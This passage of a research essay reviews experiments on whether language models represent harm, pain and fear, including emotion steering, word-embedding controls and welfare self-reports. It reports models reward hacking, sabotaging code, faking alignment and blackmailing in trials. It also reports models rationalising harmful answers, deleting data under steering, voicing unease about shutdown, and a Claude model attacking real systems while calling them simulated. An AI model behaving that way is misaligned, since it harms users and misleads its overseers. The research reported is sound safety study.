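Sofroniew and colleagues also applied the same directions to the version of the model from before post-training. Its pattern of activity was already similar to that of the post-trained model, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made directions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and directions such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active, and these shifts were much the same on neutral and difficult prompts. Because the researchers used one set of directions for both versions, they would have missed any change in the directions themselves.

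The two versions also had similar preferences, except that the post-trained model consistently ranked unsafe and dishonest activities lower. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies most of what a model represents about harm, while later training changes how the model uses those representations. But post-training includes methods other than reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reward.

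*Gemotions*, an unreviewed replication, repeated the procedure on Google's open Gemma 4 model with 171,000 stories. It again found that the directions differed mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions were, at every network depth it examined. The directions for "afraid" and "scared" were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.97. The steering results were much less convincing. Blackmail occurred in 86% of trials without steering, 89% with steering toward desperation and 82% with steering toward calm. With 100 trials per condition, differences of that size could easily be due to chance, and the high starting rate left little room for an increase.

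### What word associations can explain

A simpler explanation of these findings is that the directions reflect only the vocabulary that stories about fear share. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word embeddings, a much older technology that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on which other words tend to appear near it. These embeddings ignore word order, and "sharp" has the same numbers in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit".

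Barenholtz averaged these numbers over stories about 12 emotions, which another model had written under instructions not to name the emotion. The averages were enough to identify the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. A story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest can omit the word "desperate" and still contain many of the words that usually appear near it. Researchers therefore cannot conclude that a model represents fear or danger merely because they can read the emotion from its activity.

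The painkiller experiment is less open to this objection because its messages differ only in a number, and Barenholtz accepts that averaged word embeddings cannot test it. The embeddings cannot test the steering results either, since they produce no behaviour to steer. Barenholtz argues that evidence of anything beyond word associations in language models has to come from experiments of these kinds, but he does not claim that the models have nothing more.

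### Danger to the user, the character or the model

When a user reports an overdose and a "terrified" direction becomes active, the direction could represent the user's terror or the assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues examined dialogues in which a human and an assistant felt different emotions. They found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever was speaking and a largely separate set for those of the other participant. The same two sets appeared when they replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". They found no direction that tracked the assistant's own emotional state throughout a conversation.

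The directions mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the next few words. Their activity just before a reply predicted its emotional tone much better than their activity at the end of the user's message did. The simplest reading of the painkiller result is therefore that the model represented a danger to the user and was about to write an alarmed reply as its character, the assistant. It could do both without being in danger or feeling afraid. According to Anthropic's summary, the findings do not show whether models feel anything. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a comment from a Stanford laboratory, calls it debatable whether such findings can teach us about biological brains.

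Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a representation of harm to the model itself. They calculated a pain direction in 25 open models by comparing sentences about physical injury, grief, humiliation, moral conflict and repeated failure with sentences about fear, anger, neutral events and similar controls. They then measured its activity in 420 short conversations. The figures below show how far the average activity was above or below each model's own average, in standard deviations:

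| Conversation | Pain direction | Fear direction |
|---|---|---|
| User mistreats or threatens the model | +0.43 | +0.16 |
| User is suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 |

Threats to shut the model down activated the fear direction (+0.70) much more than the pain direction (+0.23). This is what we would expect if the fear direction responds to possible harm and the pain direction to harm already happening. Conversations about a user's migraine or broken arm produced the lowest pain activity, below casual chat.

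Barenholtz found that averaged word embeddings could also separate the pain sentences from the controls, although less accurately than the models. But Tagliabue and colleagues found that the difference between mistreatment of the model and suffering of the user was 1.03 in the language models and no more than 0.30 in any of the four sets of embeddings they tried. They also rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The pain activity's excess over neutral conversations fell by about half, so the words alone cannot explain the activity.

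Even so, these results do not establish that the model represents harm to itself. The researchers measured activity at the point where the model was about to reply, so the direction might respond to the pain of whoever speaks next. Sofroniew and colleagues' finding about speakers makes this likely. A novelist writing an insulted character's reply also has to represent the insult from that character's side. It is also unclear what would make "this harms me" accurate for a language model, since whether anything can be bad for one is disputed.

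### The same reward under different instructions

All these experiments examine models after training. To find out what reward contributes, researchers have to change either the reward or the conditions around it. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic kept the reward the same and changed the conditions. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as tricking the tests that are supposed to check a program.

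Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to sabotage code, cooperate with people who had malicious aims, and pretend to share its developers' goals, although nobody had rewarded it for these behaviors. When the training instructions instead described cheating as acceptable, the model cheated just as readily during training, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

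The reward was the same in both versions, so its size cannot explain the difference. A reward-based training rule still can, if the network already distinguishes breaking a rule from following an instruction. Such a rule roughly strengthens whatever was active when the reward arrived:

change in a feature's influence = α × reward × activity of the feature

Suppose one feature of the network stands for wrongdoing, the step size α is 0.5, and successful cheating earns a reward of 10. If the model cheats without permission, the wrongdoing feature might have an activity of 0.8, so its influence grows by 4. If the instructions allow the trick, the activity might be 0.1, so its influence grows by only 0.5. These numbers are invented and real training is far more complicated, but they show how the same reward can have different effects. What the model learned from text helps determine which features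 are strengthened, and the reward determines how much.

Another possible explanation is that, because the instructions are part of its input, the model might simply have learned to cheat when someone permits it and to behave normally otherwise. That would explain why permission prevented the other misconduct, but not why cheating without permission led to sabotage, since a sabotaged program and a tricked test look quite different. The model's training text does connect them, because people who write about cheats and saboteurs tend to disapprove of both.

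This connection is a kind of transfer, but it may not be based on harm. Passing an impossible test with a trick may injure nobody, so "misconduct" or "what a bad character would do" fits the results at least as well as "what hurts people". It is also unclear how reliably cheating leads to wider misconduct. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites later work by Jose and Stastny in which documents describing cheating as acceptable did not prevent wider misconduct once a model had learned to cheat. An idea that a model has read in documents may therefore have less effect than an instruction present while it earns the reward.

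### Rewarding a model for breaking its own rules

Khursheed and colleagues tested what happens when reward works directly against rules a model has learned. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. The last two made it easy to check whether the training had worked, because the original model did not have those preferences. The training used invented documents about the rules, examples of answers that followed them, and rewards from another model that judged whether answers complied.

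In one experiment, the researchers then rewarded harmful answers, but only for requests in a particular format. The original model gave harmful answers to 8% of new requests in that format before this training and to 82% after 60 training steps. Models that had learned the constitution reached 60% at the same point but caught up by the end. The rate rose about as slowly in a model whose constitution had left out the rule against harm, so the delay did not come from that rule in particular.

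The models differed more in the reasoning they wrote before answering. For 92% of their harmful answers, the models that had learned the constitution wrote arguments that their rules did not apply. One described a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon", and another treated a fraud as acceptable because it involved no violence. The original model wrote such arguments for 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification.

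Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and it does look like a person making excuses. An excuse would be evidence that the model represents harm, since nobody needs to argue that a shiv is small unless it matters that a shiv is a weapon. But the constitution training had included examples of reasoning that consulted the rules before answering, and later reward may have kept the habit of mentioning the rules and changed only the conclusion. The researchers did not examine the models' internal activations, so they cannot say whether a harmfulness direction was still active while the model argued that a request was harmless.

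The second experiment rewarded cheating on coding tasks. On one set of new tasks, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The other models also learned to cheat despite the constitution, but on very different tasks that involved only a single written answer, they cheated about half as often as the original. None of the models showed the most extreme kinds of wider misconduct. The results differed little whether the constitution gave no reason for its rules, called them binding, or justified them by America's interests.

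Reward overrode the rules, but it did not erase everything the models had learned before. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived. After the first experiment, the models lied little more than before, while the original model lied more. The study used one fairly small model and trained it on each constitution only once, so differences between the constitutions are especially uncertain. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that such training might have contributed to incidents in 2026 in which larger models broke rules they could state. In one, a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems while arguing that they were simulated.

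### Choices under stated pain penalties

Another way to look for a representation of harm is to tell a model that an option will hurt it. In a 2024 study, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues gave language models a game in which the stated goal was to score the most points. In some versions, the highest-scoring option came with a pain penalty, and the researchers varied the pain's stated intensity. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models each showed at least one trade-off, in which most answers switched away from points once the stated pain or pleasure passed some threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain however mild it was.

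These models are now old, but newer models would not fix the design's main weakness, which is that the penalty existed only as a description. No reward or internal signal changed when a model chose the painful option. A model that had learned how people write about pain could predict that a person would give up a few points to avoid agony but not to avoid a pinprick. The game therefore shows that models can weigh two described outcomes, which the kitchen program's single Q could not do, but it does not show that either outcome matters to them.

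Tagliabue and colleagues object that earlier designs often lacked suitable comparisons, such as a penalty unrelated to feeling. They tried to change the model's internal state instead of describing a penalty, by strengthening the pain direction in three sizes of Qwen 2.5 while the model chose between buttons. Some buttons would delete the user's photos, another model or the model itself. An animal in pain will often work for a drug that relieves it, so one might expect a model in a similar state to press whatever button offered relief.

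The models chose the destructive buttons in 0% to 5% of trials without steering, and in 51% to 94% with the pain direction strengthened. The steered models did so even when they would get nothing in return. When the steered middle-sized model had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. The model still answered factual questions as accurately as before, so the steering had not simply made it incoherent. Steering with a fear direction or with random directions produced far fewer destructive choices.

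The researchers conclude that the pain direction disrupted harm avoidance more than it prompted escape attempts. This effect on behaviour is notable, but it is nearly the opposite of what pain does for an animal that learns to protect its body. Strong pain can make people lash out, so the result does not rule out a resemblance to pain. But a pattern that leads a model to delete itself for no benefit is poor evidence that the model was trying to avoid being hurt.

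### Welfare assessments and self-reports

Developers have begun to publish their own assessments of their models' possible welfare. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical document released with the model in May 2025, reported that the model consistently preferred not to take part in harmful tasks and tended to end simulated conversations with abusive users when it could. Training a model to refuse harmful requests could produce both behaviours even if the model had no welfare.

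The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes a case that bears more directly on reward. Training had mistakenly rewarded the model for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly worked out that the answer was 24 but kept writing 48, and its comments about this grew increasingly distressed. Internal features associated with panic and frustration were active in episodes like this. The case is good evidence that the model's calculation conflicted with its rewarded habit, but much weaker evidence that the model was distressed.

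The same card reports that in interviews the model estimated a 15% to 20% chance that it was conscious. Such statements are weak evidence because training can easily change them. The Qwen models in Tagliabue and colleagues' study almost always denied feeling pain, so the researchers trained them on 1,684 short examples to remove the denials before the button experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers changed similarly during post-training. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked about Anthropic possibly withdrawing the model, the earlier version denied any strong fear of shutdown, while the finished version said it found something unsettling in the idea.

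A model that has learned from human writing could also describe pain convincingly without having any. Its text does not always reflect its internal state, since the "desperate" direction sometimes increased cheating without any sign of desperation in the text. A model's denials that it has such states are therefore no more trustworthy than its claims to have them. Before treating self-reports as informative, researchers would need to show that the reports change when the relevant internal state changes and stay the same when only the training in how to talk about that state changes.

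### Language models on the five tests

The evidence for a representation of harm separate from avoidance is stronger in language models than in any of the game-playing agents, because Zhao and colleagues could change a model's judgment about harm without simply making it refuse. They also found that when further training led models to accept harmful requests, the activity that marked those requests as harmful hardly changed. But that training had the models imitate examples, whereas in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, reward outweighed the rule against harm. If someone measured the harmfulness direction before and after that experiment, it would be a closer match to the robot arm that reaches across the hotplate for 30 points.

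Language models can describe different remedies for a burn and an electric shock, which none of the game-playing agents could do. The evidence that the models' internal representations are equally specific is weaker. Harmfulness directions differ between kinds of risk, but to show that the model uses these differences, an experimenter would still have to swap one direction for another and check that the model's advice changed to suit the new injury.

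The painkiller experiment offers encouraging evidence of revision. The "afraid" activity rose with the dose, although the trained network was the same for every dose and the model received no penalty between messages. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that activity for an emotion fell almost to zero in later layers when the text said the person was *not* feeling it. A stricter version of the experiment would first report a dangerous dose and then reveal that the tablets contained only sugar. If the model represents the danger, its fear-related activity should fall, even though the large number is still in the conversation.

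Transfer to new hazards is unusually hard to judge in a language model because it has learned from so much text. A model that warns about dry ice has almost certainly processed warnings about dry ice, so it may not have recognised a new hazard. It has still learned about the hazard without being penalised itself, as the volunteers did when Phelps told them which square meant a shock. To test whether a model can also recognise a danger that nobody has described, researchers could invent a substance, state only its physical properties, and ask the model who should keep away from it.

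The results on whose harm the model represents are mixed. The pain and fear directions responded differently to mistreatment of the model and suffering of the user, and the models represented two speakers' emotions separately. But the pain direction may track whoever speaks next. Also, none of these experiments varied what would otherwise have happened to the victim. For example, a child's wrist could be bruised by an attacker or by someone pulling the child away from a hotplate. An experimenter could describe the same bruise in both stories and check whether the harmfulness direction responds differently to the rescue and the attack.
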